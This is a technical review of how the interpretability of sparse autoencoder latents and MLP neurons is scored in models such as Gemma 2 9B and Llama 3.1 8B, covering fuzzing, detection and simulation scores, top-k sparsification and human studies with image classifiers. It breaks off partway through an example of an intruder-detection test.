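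One such latent makes Gemma write words related to reputation. It is active where those words are likely to come next, a complicated property of a text, and its detection score is only 0.6. The "John" neuron in Llama has the same problem. The comparison with neurons uses only fuzzing and detection, so units like these count as hard to interpret.

### How far the scores agree

Paulo and colleagues computed correlations between the scores over 600 descriptions of latents (800 according to the main text). They also had people read 700 passages with descriptions of 81 latents and rate how well each description fit, from 1 (unrelated to the text) to 4 (describes the activation of the tokens). The last column below shows rank correlations, and the others show ordinary correlations.

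| | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | – | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.74 | – | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Simulation | 0.70 | 0.45 | – | 0.60 |
| Embedding | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.34 |

Fuzzing is similar to simulation because both depend on finding the right tokens. Detection is more like embedding because both score whole passages. Embedding and surprisal agree well with each other (0.79) but poorly with human judgments, so they are better suited to quick checks than to comparing latents with neurons.

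Fuzzing matches the human ratings at least as well as simulation does and costs much less, which is a good reason to use it on latents. However, the raters judged only latents, so fuzzing scores could still be misleading for neurons, which have a different pattern of activation.

In *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne later applied Delphi, the software library that grew out of this pipeline, to an SAE for the smaller model Gemma 2 2B. They judged 19 of the first 50 descriptions faulty. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described a latent's input when its output better explained its role, three were hard to read and two were factually wrong.

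They then asked interpretability researchers to try their own prompts on 27 latents, increase the latents' activations, and write careful descriptions. These descriptions got an average detection score of 58%, against 85% for Delphi's. For one latent, Delphi's description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. The human description, which added that the latent also responds to "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%.

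Parkhamchuk and Payne think the qualifications confuse the scorer. The sample is small, and they judged the human descriptions better by criteria that those descriptions were meant to satisfy. Still, a 27-point gap is hard to explain if detection measures only a description's accuracy. Detection seems to also measure how easily a language model can apply the description. A unit with a precise but complicated role would then score worse than a unit with a simple one, even if both descriptions were correct.

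The scores can also be too high. Most latents are active on less than 0.1% of the text, so a random inactive passage almost never resembles an active one. A description that is too broad, like "stop" for the "don't stop" unit, will therefore pass. EleutherAI noticed the problem in July 2024, when it published a first version of the pipeline. It asked a model to write new passages from the descriptions, and for a significant fraction of descriptions the passages did not activate the latent. According to Delphi's documentation, users can now choose inactive passages that resemble the active ones, which makes the test harder.

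In that first version, EleutherAI also found that the scorer was very bad at spotting wrongly marked passages in the fuzzing test, even though the wrong marks were on random tokens. Much of a fuzzing score could therefore come from accepting correct marks, which the scorer can also do with a vague description.

### The scores of latents and neurons

Paulo and colleagues compared latents with neurons by keeping the 32 or 256 most strongly active neurons on each token, setting the rest to zero and putting the neurons through the same pipeline as the latents. In the larger Gemma SAEs, between 30 and 66 latents are active on a token, depending on the layer. Keeping 32 neurons roughly matches this, but the match alone doesn't make the comparison fair.

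The table gives the median score in each group, with the range of the middle half in parentheses.

| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| **Baselines** | | |
| Random descriptions | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) | 0.51 (0.45–0.58) |
| SAE, randomly initialized | 0.55 (0.50–0.60) | 0.54 (0.50–0.59) |
| **Gemma 2 9B** | | |
| SAE, 131k latents | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) |
| SAE, 16k latents | 0.73 (0.63–0.83) | 0.70 (0.59–0.79) |
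| Neurons, top 32 | 0.62 (0.54–0.70) | 0.59 (0.53–0.64) |
| Neurons, top 256 | 0.59 (0.53–0.65) | 0.57 (0.52–0.62) |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | | |
| SAE on the residual stream, 262k latents | 0.81 (0.71–0.86) | 0.83 (0.68–0.85) |
| SAE on MLP outputs, 262k latents | 0.79 (0.69–0.86) | 0.79 (0.64–0.85) |
| Neurons, top 32 | 0.55 (0.51–0.62) | 0.53 (0.50–0.59) |
| Neurons, top 256 | 0.54 (0.49–0.60) | 0.53 (0.50–0.57) |

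Latents score higher than neurons in both models and on both tests. Because guessing gives 0.5, the differences are larger than they may look. In Gemma, the median fuzzing score is 0.26 above chance for the larger SAE and 0.12 above chance for the top 32 neurons, a little under half as much. In Llama, the figures are 0.31 and 0.05.

In Gemma, neuron and latent scores overlap somewhat, which the medians don't show. A quarter of its top-32 neurons have fuzzing scores of 0.70 or more, while a quarter of the latents in the larger SAE score 0.67 or less. A randomly chosen neuron would therefore sometimes be easier to describe than a randomly chosen latent. The overlap is much smaller in Llama, where three quarters of the neurons score 0.62 or less on fuzzing and three quarters of the residual-stream latents score at least 0.71.

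The randomly initialized SAE is a baseline for how well latents score without training. Its 131,072 latents point in random directions, and it keeps only the 50 most active on each token. The language model itself is trained, so this differs from training an SAE on a random network. The random latents still score slightly above chance, presumably because similar pieces of text produce similar activations, so even a random direction responds to passages that have something in common.

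Llama's neurons do no better than this baseline. This is surprising because the architecture singles out the neuron axes, so one would expect them to be at least somewhat easier to interpret than random directions. The baseline is only a rough match for Llama, because Paulo and colleagues chose its sparsity to resemble the Gemma SAEs. But if the scores are right, the description of a typical Llama neuron hardly helps predict when the neuron is active. Gemma's neurons score clearly above the baseline, and it's not obvious why the two models differ so much.

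In the earlier comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet, the latents came from the residual stream and so had access to more information than the neurons did. Llama's MLP latents avoid this problem because their SAE reads the output of an MLP layer, which comes entirely from that layer's neurons. In the table, they score only slightly below the residual-stream latents and far above the neurons.

Latents in the smaller Gemma SAE score 0.11 higher than the top 32 neurons on both tests. The SAE has 16,384 latents and a layer of Gemma 2 9B has 14,336 neurons, so the latents can't owe much of this lead to being more numerous. Having eight times as many latents adds only another 0.03 on fuzzing and 0.04 on detection. This agrees with the test in Pythia-70M, where an SAE with as many latents as the layer had neurons also did better than the neurons.

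Sparser neurons score slightly higher, which is consistent with weak activations being hard to explain. Reducing k from 256 neurons to 32 raises the median fuzzing score by 0.03 in Gemma and 0.01 in Llama. At that rate, removing more of the weak activations would not raise the neurons' scores to match the latents', but two values of k are too few to tell whether the trend continues.

### Millions of descriptions and hundreds of scores

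The "millions" in the paper's title refers to descriptions. Putting a 131,072-latent SAE on each of Gemma's 42 layers gives 5.5 million latents in total, and Paulo and colleagues released descriptions for several sets of SAEs. They tested far fewer, and their comparisons of different ways to write descriptions used somewhat more than 500 latents.

Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing descriptions for a million latents costs about $200. Scoring the descriptions with both fuzzing and detection, on 100 passages each, would cost about $12,600 with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer. Scoring them by simulation would cost at least $36,000.

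A few hundred units are enough to compare medians. With 500 units in a group and a spread like that of the Gemma latents, the sampling error in the median would be about 0.01. The gap of 0.14 between latents and top-32 neurons is therefore much too large to be due to chance, and the gap of 0.03 between the two Gemma SAEs is probably real too. Scoring more units would not fix a bias in the test, because the bias would affect a million scores in the same way as 500.

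The sample also leaves out the rarest latents. In the larger Gemma SAE, 30% of latents were active fewer than 200 times in the 10 million tokens, and 15% were never active. A latent needs 40 passages for the explainer and another 100 for the scorer, so many of these could not be scored. This is partly due to the choice of text, since on a dataset closer to the SAE's training data, only 15% were active fewer than 200 times and 1% were never active. The medians therefore cover only latents that are active reasonably often, which leaves out part of what the SAE has learned.

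Paulo and colleagues give the size of the Llama SAEs as 262k latents in the comparison and in the list of released descriptions, but as 65k in an appendix on the SAEs they used. The larger number is probably right. The "64x" in the name of EleutherAI's published SAEs, *sae-llama-3.1-8b-64x*, is the expansion factor, and 64 times the 4,096 dimensions of Llama's residual stream is 262,144. Neuronpedia, a public database of latents, has an entry of the same size, *29-ELEUTHER_GP-RES-262K*. With either number, the SAE has several times as many latents as a layer of Llama has neurons, so the comparison would mean much the same.

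Paulo and colleagues included the claim about neurons in their October 2024 abstract, but the abstract they published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025 doesn't mention neurons' scores. They still make the claim in the body of the paper, where they write that sparser neurons are more interpretable but do significantly worse than SAEs.

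## What top-k sparsification does to neurons

EleutherAI zeroed all but the k most strongly active neurons on each token, which removed weak activations, as an SAE does for its latents. This changes which passages count as activating a neuron. Two sets of units with the same number active on each token can still differ a lot in sparsity.

### Six neurons and two tokens

Suppose a layer has six neurons and k is 2. The table gives each neuron's activations on two tokens and its usual activation range.

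| Neuron | Usual range | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 to 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | −0.3 to 0.3 | −2.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | −0.1 to 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.0 to 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | −0.4 to 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 6 | −0.3 to 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

On token A the two largest activations are 1.4 and 0.9, so top-k keeps neurons 4 and 1 and zeroes the rest. On token B it keeps the same two neurons. If we rank activations by absolute value instead, top-k keeps neurons 2 and 4 on token A. This choice matters in models with gated neurons, such as Llama and Gemma, where a strongly negative activation can have a large effect. The "John" neuron in Llama promotes its word only when its activation is negative, and ranking by signed value would zero the neuron in those cases.

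Top-k keeps neuron 4 on both tokens even though its activations are ordinary for it and probably reveal little about the text. Neuron 3's activation of 0.6 on token B is three times the top of its usual range and may well be meaningful, but top-k discards it because two other neurons have larger activations.

There is no good reason to compare different neurons' activations directly. If we halve a neuron's input vector $w_{\text{in}}$ and double its output vector, its activation halves and the model behaves exactly as before, but top-k becomes less likely to keep the neuron. Multiplying each activation by the length of the neuron's output vector before ranking would correct for this. Without a correction, top-k partly selects neurons that happen to have large activations and short output vectors.

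### Two meanings of "equally sparse"

We can match neurons and latents on L0, the number of units active on an average token, or on firing rate, the share of tokens on which an average unit is active. The two are related by

$$\text{mean firing rate} = \frac{\text{L0}}{\text{number of units}}$$

so they agree only when both sets have the same number of units. For Gemma 2 9B, assuming that "neurons" means the 14,336 hidden units of an MLP layer, the figures are as follows. The L0 values for the SAEs are typical ones, since they vary by layer.

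| Units | L0 | Number of units | Mean firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, 16k latents | 35 | 16,384 | 0.21% |
| SAE, 131k latents | 50 | 131,072 | 0.04% |
| Neurons, top 32 | 32 | 14,336 | 0.22% |
| Neurons, top 256 | 256 | 14,336 | 1.79% |

Keeping 32 neurons matches the smaller SAE in both senses. It matches the larger SAE only roughly in L0, and the average neuron is still active about six times as often as the average latent. To match the larger SAE's firing rate, we would need

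$$k = 14{,}336 \times \frac{50}{131{,}072} \approx 5$$

The mismatch could be larger in Llama, whose SAEs have about 18 times as many latents as a layer has neurons. Keeping 32 neurons would therefore match the firing rate of an SAE with 585 latents active on each token.

L0 is the better measure if the goal is to explain what a model does on one token, because it is the number of units someone would have to read. But detection and fuzzing score one unit at a time, so firing rate matters more for them, and the smaller Gemma SAE is the fairer comparison. Its latents keep most of the larger SAE's lead over the top 32 neurons, so the difference in firing rate can't be the main reason latents scored higher, at least if the neurons really were MLP neurons.

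Averages also hide differences between units. If all latents in the larger SAE were active equally often, each would be active about 3,800 times in 10 million tokens, but 30% were active fewer than 200 times. Top-k can make neurons just as uneven. In the six-neuron example, the mean firing rate is one third, but two neurons are active on both tokens and the other four on neither.

### Which units did EleutherAI sparsify?

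Paulo and colleagues never define "neurons". The word could mean the MLP's hidden units, as it does in this report, but researchers sometimes use it for the coordinates of the MLP's output, the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. Each of these coordinates mixes contributions from every hidden unit and is added to the stream without passing through a nonlinearity.

Arora and colleagues point out that earlier work on circuits, small groups of units that are enough to reproduce some behavior, used MLP outputs as its neuron baseline. When they looked for the circuits that Llama 3.1 8B uses to match verbs to their subjects, those made of hidden units were about a hundred times smaller than those made of MLP outputs. A comparison with MLP outputs would show very little about whether neurons are interpretable.

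It would also change the firing rates. Gemma's MLP output has 3,584 coordinates, so keeping 32 gives a mean firing rate of 0.89%, about four times that of the smaller SAE, and keeping 256 gives 7.1%. Matching the smaller SAE's rate would require a k of about 8, and matching the larger one's would require a k of 1 or 2. For Llama's 4,096 coordinates, keeping 32 gives 0.78% and keeping 256 gives 6.3%.

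The scores are inconclusive. Llama's neurons scored about the same as the random latents, as one would expect from MLP outputs, since little in the architecture distinguishes those coordinates from random directions. But Gemma's neurons scored higher than the random latents, and EleutherAI presumably treated both models the same way.

The README for the paper's code explains how to load several families of SAEs, but it doesn't mention neurons or specify whether the ranking used signed or absolute activations. Delphi's documentation points to a legacy branch of the code, *article_version*, for the scripts behind the experiments. Settling these points would require tracing the activations through those scripts.

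It is also unclear which neurons EleutherAI left out. The README's example settings require at least 200 activating examples for each unit. If the same minimum applied to neurons, it probably removed fewer neurons than latents, because at k = 32 the average MLP neuron is active about 22,000 times in 10 million tokens. Very rare latents were almost never interpretable in Anthropic's one-layer model, so removing them may favor the SAE.

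### How sparsity affects a score

Top-k removes weak activations that are hard to describe. It can also raise a neuron's detection score just by making the neuron active less often, because passages that activate a rarely active unit are easier to tell from random ones.

Two hypothetical units each have a description that fits every passage that activates the unit and some passages that don't activate it. The scorer applies both descriptions without mistakes.

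| | Rare unit | Common unit |
|---|---|---|
| Passages that activate the unit | 0.1% | 10% |
| Passages that fit the description | 1% | 50% |
| Share of fitting passages that activate the unit | 10% | 20% |
| Detection score | 0.995 | 0.78 |

Both descriptions are much too broad, and the rare unit's is worse. Only one in ten passages that fit its description activates the unit, compared with one in five for the common unit. The rare unit still gets a nearly perfect score. A random inactive passage has less than a 1% chance of fitting its description, compared with 44% for the common unit, so the rare unit's test almost never includes a passage that would expose the mistake.

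Paulo and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They write that random passages can't show whether a latent responds to a token in general or only in a particular context. They also expect the results to become less precise as SAEs grow and their latents become more specific. The same effect would favor their larger SAE over neurons, and neurons at k = 32 over neurons at k = 256.

This problem affects fuzzing less, because its wrong answers come from other tokens in passages that do activate the unit. The larger Gemma SAE leads the top 32 neurons by 0.14 on fuzzing and 0.15 on detection. If random passages were the main reason for the lead, we would expect it to be clearly larger on detection.

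The randomly initialized SAE is further evidence that sparsity alone isn't enough. It is about as sparse as the larger trained SAE in both senses, but it scores barely above chance. An easy contrast only helps if some description fits most of the passages that activate the unit, and a random direction often seems to have no such description.

Gemma's top 32 neurons were easier to describe than random directions. They scored higher than the random latents even though, if they are MLP units, the average neuron is active about six times as often. This is modest evidence that Gemma's neuron axes are meaningful.

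### The missing baseline

The comparison table has no row for neurons without sparsification. Paulo and colleagues base their claim that sparser neurons are more interpretable on the small change in scores from k = 256 to k = 32. That change doesn't measure how much the neurons gained from sparsification as a whole.

A practical reason for leaving that row out is that the pipeline needs passages in which a unit is inactive, and a gated neuron is almost never exactly zero. Similarly, Paulo and colleagues say they used top-k in their random SAE because their way of sampling passages needs sparsity to work properly.

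One could count a neuron as active only when its activation exceeds some threshold. *Do we need sparsity afterall*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that neurons in the smaller model Gemma 2 2B exceed its threshold on 10–25% of tokens. If activations were spread evenly over the text, a neuron would be inactive throughout a passage of $n$ tokens with probability $(1 - p)^n$, where $p$ is its firing rate. For passages of 32 tokens, this is about 3% at a firing rate of 10% and 0.01% at 25%. Real activations cluster, so the true shares would be higher, but inactive passages would still be scarce and perhaps unusual. By the same formula, an average MLP neuron would be inactive in 56% of passages at k = 256 and 93% at k = 32.

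In this experiment, top-k therefore both removes weak activations that may be hard to explain and makes neurons sparse enough for the tests to run. Simulation scoring doesn't need inactive passages, and neither does fuzzing, which needs only inactive tokens. Either method could have shown how neurons score with all their activations.

### Differences that top-k leaves in place

Top-k doesn't change where in the model units come from, and only Llama's MLP latents clearly come from the same place as the neurons. Paulo and colleagues also used Gemma MLP SAEs with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 32 to 73, depending on the layer, and released descriptions of the latents. These would have been a close match for neurons in location, number and sparsity. But the table has only one row for a Gemma SAE of that size, and the row isn't labeled as MLP or residual stream.

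SAEs and MLP layers also differ in their number of units, which changing k does not affect. An MLP layer has 14,336 neurons even when only five are active on a token. The larger Gemma SAE has nine times as many latents, so each latent can be narrower.

Training is the hardest difference to remove. An SAE learns to reconstruct its input from a small number of latents, so the latents it keeps on a token are meant to be sufficient for that. The model learned to predict text with all its neurons available, and nothing in its training required a layer's 32 largest activations to be sufficient on their own. Top-k may separate a neuron's important activations from its unimportant ones, or it may remove part of a signal that the model spreads over hundreds of neurons. Interpretability scores can't distinguish these cases, but one can measure how much worse the model predicts text when the weaker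 activations are set to zero, as Goodfire later did.

This difference can be fair to neurons if the claim is that SAEs produce more interpretable units than the ones a model already has, because training for sparsity is part of what an SAE offers. It is a problem if someone takes the result as evidence about the units in which the model itself represents things.

### A separate cutoff for each neuron

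One can also rank tokens for each neuron, rather than neurons on each token, and keep only the neuron's strongest activations, so that each neuron has its own cutoff. In the six-neuron example, keeping only activations outside a neuron's usual range would leave neuron 2 active on token A and neuron 3 active on token B, with neuron 4 inactive on both. The scale of a neuron's activations no longer matters, and all neurons can have the same firing rate, but the number of active neurons can vary from token to token.

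The research lab Transluce did something close to this in the same month that EleutherAI published its comparison. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of the model that EleutherAI studied. They make clear what they mean by a neuron, stating that they use the activation after the gate.

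They searched a million chatbot conversations and a 10-billion-token sample of web text for the passages that most strongly activate each neuron, treating positive and negative activations separately. The two signs sometimes have related meanings. One neuron's most negative activations are on text about the West Coast of the United States, such as Puget Sound and the Pacific Northwest, while its positive examples include beers from the East Coast and ski routes in the eastern Sierra. Combining the two signs would make either half of this pattern harder to find.

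Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o-mini to write neuron descriptions. For each neuron and sign, they gave it 10 to 20 of these passages, with the strongly activating tokens marked, and it generated 25 candidate descriptions. They scored each candidate by simulation, usually on the 20 strongest passages from a held-out part of the data and five random ones, and kept the highest-scoring one.

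Generating several candidate descriptions of a neuron and keeping the best can raise its score a lot. For the positive activations of one neuron in the last layer, an earlier version of the explainer produced five descriptions with scores of 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The best one listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", and the worst mentioned technical information and official documentation. An experimenter who got only one of the four poor descriptions would have concluded that the neuron was hard to interpret. EleutherAI's README describes generating an explanation for each unit but doesn't describe choosing the best of several, so some of its low scores, for latents as well as neurons, may come from a poor description.

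Choi and colleagues compared the automatic descriptions with a human expert's for 100 random neurons, using one activation sign for each. The expert was one of the authors, could check descriptions against the simulator, and tried about three per neuron. On another held-out set of passages, the average correlation was 0.61 for the automatic descriptions and 0.55 for the expert's. But Choi and colleagues had trained the simulator, a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on descriptions similar to the ones it was scoring. When they used an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B model instead, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34.

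These figures measure something different from EleutherAI's median detection score for neurons in nearly the same model, which was 0.53 and looks much worse. Chance is 0 for a correlation and 0.5 for a detection score. EleutherAI also tested on the whole activation range, while Choi and colleagues tested mostly on the very strongest activations. The top 20 passages are less than one in ten thousand of those in the held-out data, a far stricter cutoff than k = 32.

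Paulo and colleagues also scored about 100 latents from the larger Gemma SAE by simulation, again with Llama 3.1 70B predicting the activations. The median score for these EleutherAI latents was 0.29, which is 0.09 lower than for Transluce's neurons. This gap doesn't show that neurons are more interpretable than latents, because the two studies used different passages, explainers and subject models, and only Transluce selected the best of 25 descriptions. It does suggest that the choice of protocol can affect scores as much as the choice of unit.

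Choi and colleagues didn't score any latents, so we can't use their study to rank latents against neurons. But it does show that many Llama neurons have a describable pattern in their strongest activations, which one would not guess from EleutherAI's scores. The average score also hides a split in layers 14–18 and 30–31, where the distribution of scores has two peaks. These layers seem to contain one group of neurons that are fairly easy to describe and another that are not.

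The strongest activations may also be unrepresentative. Choi and colleagues sometimes found that the behavior they wanted to explain depended on weaker activations, which their descriptions might not cover. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. A strict cutoff for each neuron would remove many of these activations and raise the score, but the model would still use them.

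### Sparsity built into training

Top-k and separate cutoffs both work on a model that has already finished training. In 2022, two years before EleutherAI's comparison, Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic tried to make neurons sparser during training instead, in *Softmax Linear Units*. They replaced the usual nonlinearity in the MLP with a function they called SoLU:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

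Here $x_i$ is the input to neuron $i$, and the sum runs over all the neurons in the layer. The fraction is close to 1 for a neuron whose input is much larger than the others, and close to 0 for the rest. With four neurons and inputs of 4, 1, 0 and 0, the outputs are about 3.7, 0.05, 0 and 0. If all four inputs are 1, each output is 0.25. SoLU is thus a soft version of top-k, in which strong activations suppress weak ones on the same token. Unlike top-k sparsification, SoLU lets the model adapt to this suppression as it learns.

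The researchers looked at text that strongly activated each neuron and judged whether a plausible explanation was easy to find. This was a rather generous test, and about 35% of neurons in ordinary models passed it. With SoLU, the share rose to about 60%, a large improvement that didn't require an SAE.

However, SoLU on its own made the models worse at predicting text. To recover the lost performance, the researchers added a normalization step after it, which rescales the layer's activations and can make small ones matter again. They found signs that the models used this step to carry information in weak activations spread over many neurons. SoLU may therefore have made some features easier to see and others harder, and a test based on the strongest activations would detect only the improvement.

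## Tests without written descriptions

Simulation, detection and fuzzing all score a unit by testing a language model's written description of it. A low score may mean that the unit responds to unrelated things, or that the explainer missed a pattern, as happened with EleutherAI's latent for leftover food.

These scores also assume that a clear pattern has a short description. Many people can recognize a friend's handwriting but couldn't say in a sentence what distinguishes it. A unit that responded to a pattern like this would score badly however good the explainer was. Paulo and Belrose (2026) raise both objections in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, although Paulo was also the first author of EleutherAI's comparison. They call a latent interpretable if people can tell which passages activate it, even if they can't explain how.

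Either problem could distort a comparison of neurons with latents. For example, a neuron with two clear meanings needs a longer description than a latent with one.

### How much depends on the description

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much scores change when the latents stay the same. They varied the text corpus, the random choice of passages, the explainer and the wording of the description, using SAEs for the language models Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. Together, these choices caused more variation in all four scores than the SAE's architecture did.

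Their measure of stability is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents, so 1 means each latent always gets the same score. When they only reworded the descriptions, detection was fairly stable (0.82 for Pythia and 0.93 for Apertus), but fuzzing was not (0.24 and 0.27). When they changed the explainer, stability was 0.75 for Pythia and 0.85 for Apertus on detection, and 0.30 and 0.13 on fuzzing.

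A fuzzing score is therefore weak evidence about any single latent, but averages are much steadier. The mean detection score for Pythia's latents stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on four corpora that ranged from general web text to computer code. EleutherAI compared medians, so this random instability is unlikely to explain the gap it found between latents and neurons, though a systematic disadvantage for neurons still could.

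A scorer can even do well on fuzzing without reading the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests of GPT-2 small latents on Neuronpedia, where correctly marked passages had 1.9 marks on average and wrongly marked ones had 3.6. A rule that only counts marks, and is given the number in wrongly marked passages, reached an accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had done the scoring.

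However, the scorers don't seem to have relied on this shortcut. When Chen removed the difference in marks, neither the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B nor the gap between the two Gemma SAEs from EleutherAI's table changed. Chen concludes that the level of a score is weak evidence about the description, but doesn't find that published rankings are wrong.

One response is to keep descriptions and measure their failures separately, as *FADE* (2025) does with four scores that cover the description, the unit's response to the concept and the unit's causal role. The alternative is to leave descriptions out, which researchers first did on a large scale with images.

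### People judging images

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) asked people to find the pattern that a unit responds to. Of the 481 participants they recruited online, 392 completed the experiments successfully, compared with a single rater in Anthropic's 2023 study.

The experiments used two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. In these convolutional networks, a "neuron" is a channel that responds to the same pattern at every position in an image. The researchers measured activations after a ReLU, so the neurons form a privileged basis, as they do in a language model's MLP. They picked 80 neurons from each network, spread over 43 layers of ResNet50 and 11 of VGG16.

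In each trial, a participant saw nine images on the right that strongly activated a unit and nine on the left that hardly activated it. Two more images appeared between them, and the participant had to choose the one that shared the pattern on the right, without having to name the pattern. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

The alternatives to neurons came from non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), a simpler method than an SAE. For each neuron, Colin and colleagues took the 300 images that activated it most and collected the activations of its whole layer in a matrix $A$. NMF approximates this matrix as

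$$A \approx Z D^{T}, \qquad Z \geq 0,\; D \geq 0$$

Each of the ten columns of $D$ is a direction in the layer, and $Z$ records how strongly each direction is present. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest across the 300 images. If a neuron responded mostly to trams and sometimes to dogs, this procedure would ideally find a direction for trams and another for dogs, and keep the one for trams.

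| Experiment | Network | Neurons | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II, similar objects on both sides | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III, similar objects on both sides | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Participants did better with directions than with neurons in every experiment, but the advantage was not enormous, and they could usually solve the task for neurons too. An earlier study that used the same task found 83.0% accuracy for ResNet50 neurons, so accuracy differed almost as much between the two samples of neurons as between neurons and directions in Experiment I.

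Experiment II is more convincing because it reduced a flaw in the task. If the left side shows monkeys and the right side doesn't, a participant can reject the monkey without understanding the unit. Colin and colleagues therefore looked for weakly activating images with the same kinds of objects as the strongly activating ones. The gap grew to 8.9 points, with participants answering wrongly 23.8% of the time for neurons and 14.9% for directions. Colin and colleagues believe the fix only partly worked.

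The design also avoids one problem in EleutherAI's comparison. It represents every unit with images from that unit's own top 150, so neurons can't score worse just because they are active more often. But this means the experiments tested only strong activations.

The choice of directions favors NMF somewhat, because the tested direction represents only the most common pattern among the images that activate a neuron, while the neuron represents everything that activates it. Colin and colleagues did not test the other nine directions, some of which may have been noise. The result supports the claim that one can extract a clearer pattern from a neuron's images. It is weaker evidence that a complete dictionary for the layer would be clearer than the layer's neurons, a question they leave to future work.

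They also estimated how much the network's score for a class depends on each unit, whether a direction or a neuron. For the 300 images that activated each unit most strongly, they multiplied the unit's activation by the gradient of the class score. By this estimate, directions and neurons were about equally important in ResNet50, and directions were slightly more important in VGG16. They did not test this by switching the units off.

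### Is a spread-out direction in superposition?

Colin and colleagues suggest that the neurons were harder to interpret because of superposition. To test this, they measured how far each direction $d$ is spread over the $p$ neurons in its layer:

$$H(d) = \frac{\sqrt{p} - \|d\|_1 / \|d\|_2}{\sqrt{p} - 1}$$

A direction made up of one neuron scores 1, and one spread evenly over all neurons scores 0. The average score was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. In a 512-neuron layer, a direction spread evenly over about 195 neurons would score 0.40, and one spread evenly over about 166 would score 0.45.

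So the directions are far from single neurons. But NMF finds neurons that are active together, and neurons can be active together without superposition. A tram might activate a wheel neuron, a window neuron and a rail neuron, each with one clear meaning, and the tram direction would include all three. The final abstract appropriately describes ResNet50's representations as only "potentially more superposed".

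### A score for similar images

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) uses a formula instead of a human judge to test whether the images that activate a unit resemble each other. It examines CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

A separate image model turns each image into a vector, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity of images $n$ and $m$. The unit's activations $a_n$ are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The monosemanticity score is the average similarity over all pairs, weighted by the activations:

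$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}$$

(The printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead, but then sparse units couldn't reach the high scores in the paper.)

In every layer tested, the original units scored about 0.01 and the latents scored higher. In SAEs with as many latents as there were original units, the latents averaged 0.03 to 0.05 after layer 11 and 0.12 to 0.17 in the last three places tested. In one of these SAEs, about 90% of latents scored higher than the original units.

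This is almost no evidence about neurons in the sense used here, because the "neurons" are coordinates of CLIP's residual stream or of its final output, which lack a privileged basis. They are also all active on each image, while only about 20 latents are.

The formula gives much lower scores to such dense units. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images show koalas. Each pair of koala images has a similarity of 0.9, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.01. A unit with an activation of 1 on the koalas and 0 on everything else scores 0.9. If its activation is instead 0 on one other image and 0.5 on all the rest, it scores 0.01 because the half-million pairs of other images far outweigh the koala pairs, even though the same ten koalas still activate it most strongly.

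The results fit this explanation. Within each layer, the original units' scores were nearly identical, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004, as expected if each score is close to the average similarity of all images. The latents' scores also rose sharply with sparsity. In one series of SAEs, the average was 0.07 with 50 latents active on an image, 0.16 with 20, and 0.37 with one.

Pach and colleagues validated the score against human judgment. For 1,000 pairs of units, they showed 71 participants the 16 images that activated each unit most strongly and asked which set was more focused on one thing. The majority agreed with the score 79% of the time, and more than 90% of the time when the two scores were furthest apart. But agreement was only 66% when the scores differed by 0.1 to 0.2, which is about the difference between a typical latent in the last layer and an original unit. They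 don't report agreement by kind of unit, so the study can't replace a direct comparison of latents and neurons.

### From images to text

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components were more interpretable than neurons in the image classifier AlexNet. Cunningham's group found no such advantage in an MLP layer of the language model Pythia-70M, though it used simulation scoring instead of human judges.

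Depth also had different effects in the image and language models. Colin and colleagues found that directions became easier to interpret in deeper layers (correlations of 0.35 and 0.38 with depth), while neurons showed no significant trend. In Pythia-70M's residual stream, latents lost most of their advantage in the last layers. A likely reason is that an image classifier's late layers represent objects that a viewer can see in the image, while a language model's late layers predict the next token, which isn't in the text yet.

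NMF requires activations that are never negative, so it doesn't directly apply to the gated neurons of Llama or Gemma. Pach and colleagues also point out that people can recognize an image by itself but often need context to understand a word. The image experiments make it more plausible that learned directions can be clearer than neurons even where the architecture favors the neuron axes, but we need a similar test on text to learn how large the difference is in a language model.

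### Finding the odd one out

Paulo and Belrose built a test for SAE latents that needs no written descriptions. They show a judge five 32-token passages, four of which activate the latent. The fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one, and the judge has to find it. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

For example, shortened from their own illustration, with marked tokens in bold:

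1. 2000 **kg** of steel were
2. 10 **tons** of wheat in
3. The dog **was** walking in
4. 2 **g** of sand
5. 60 **mg**

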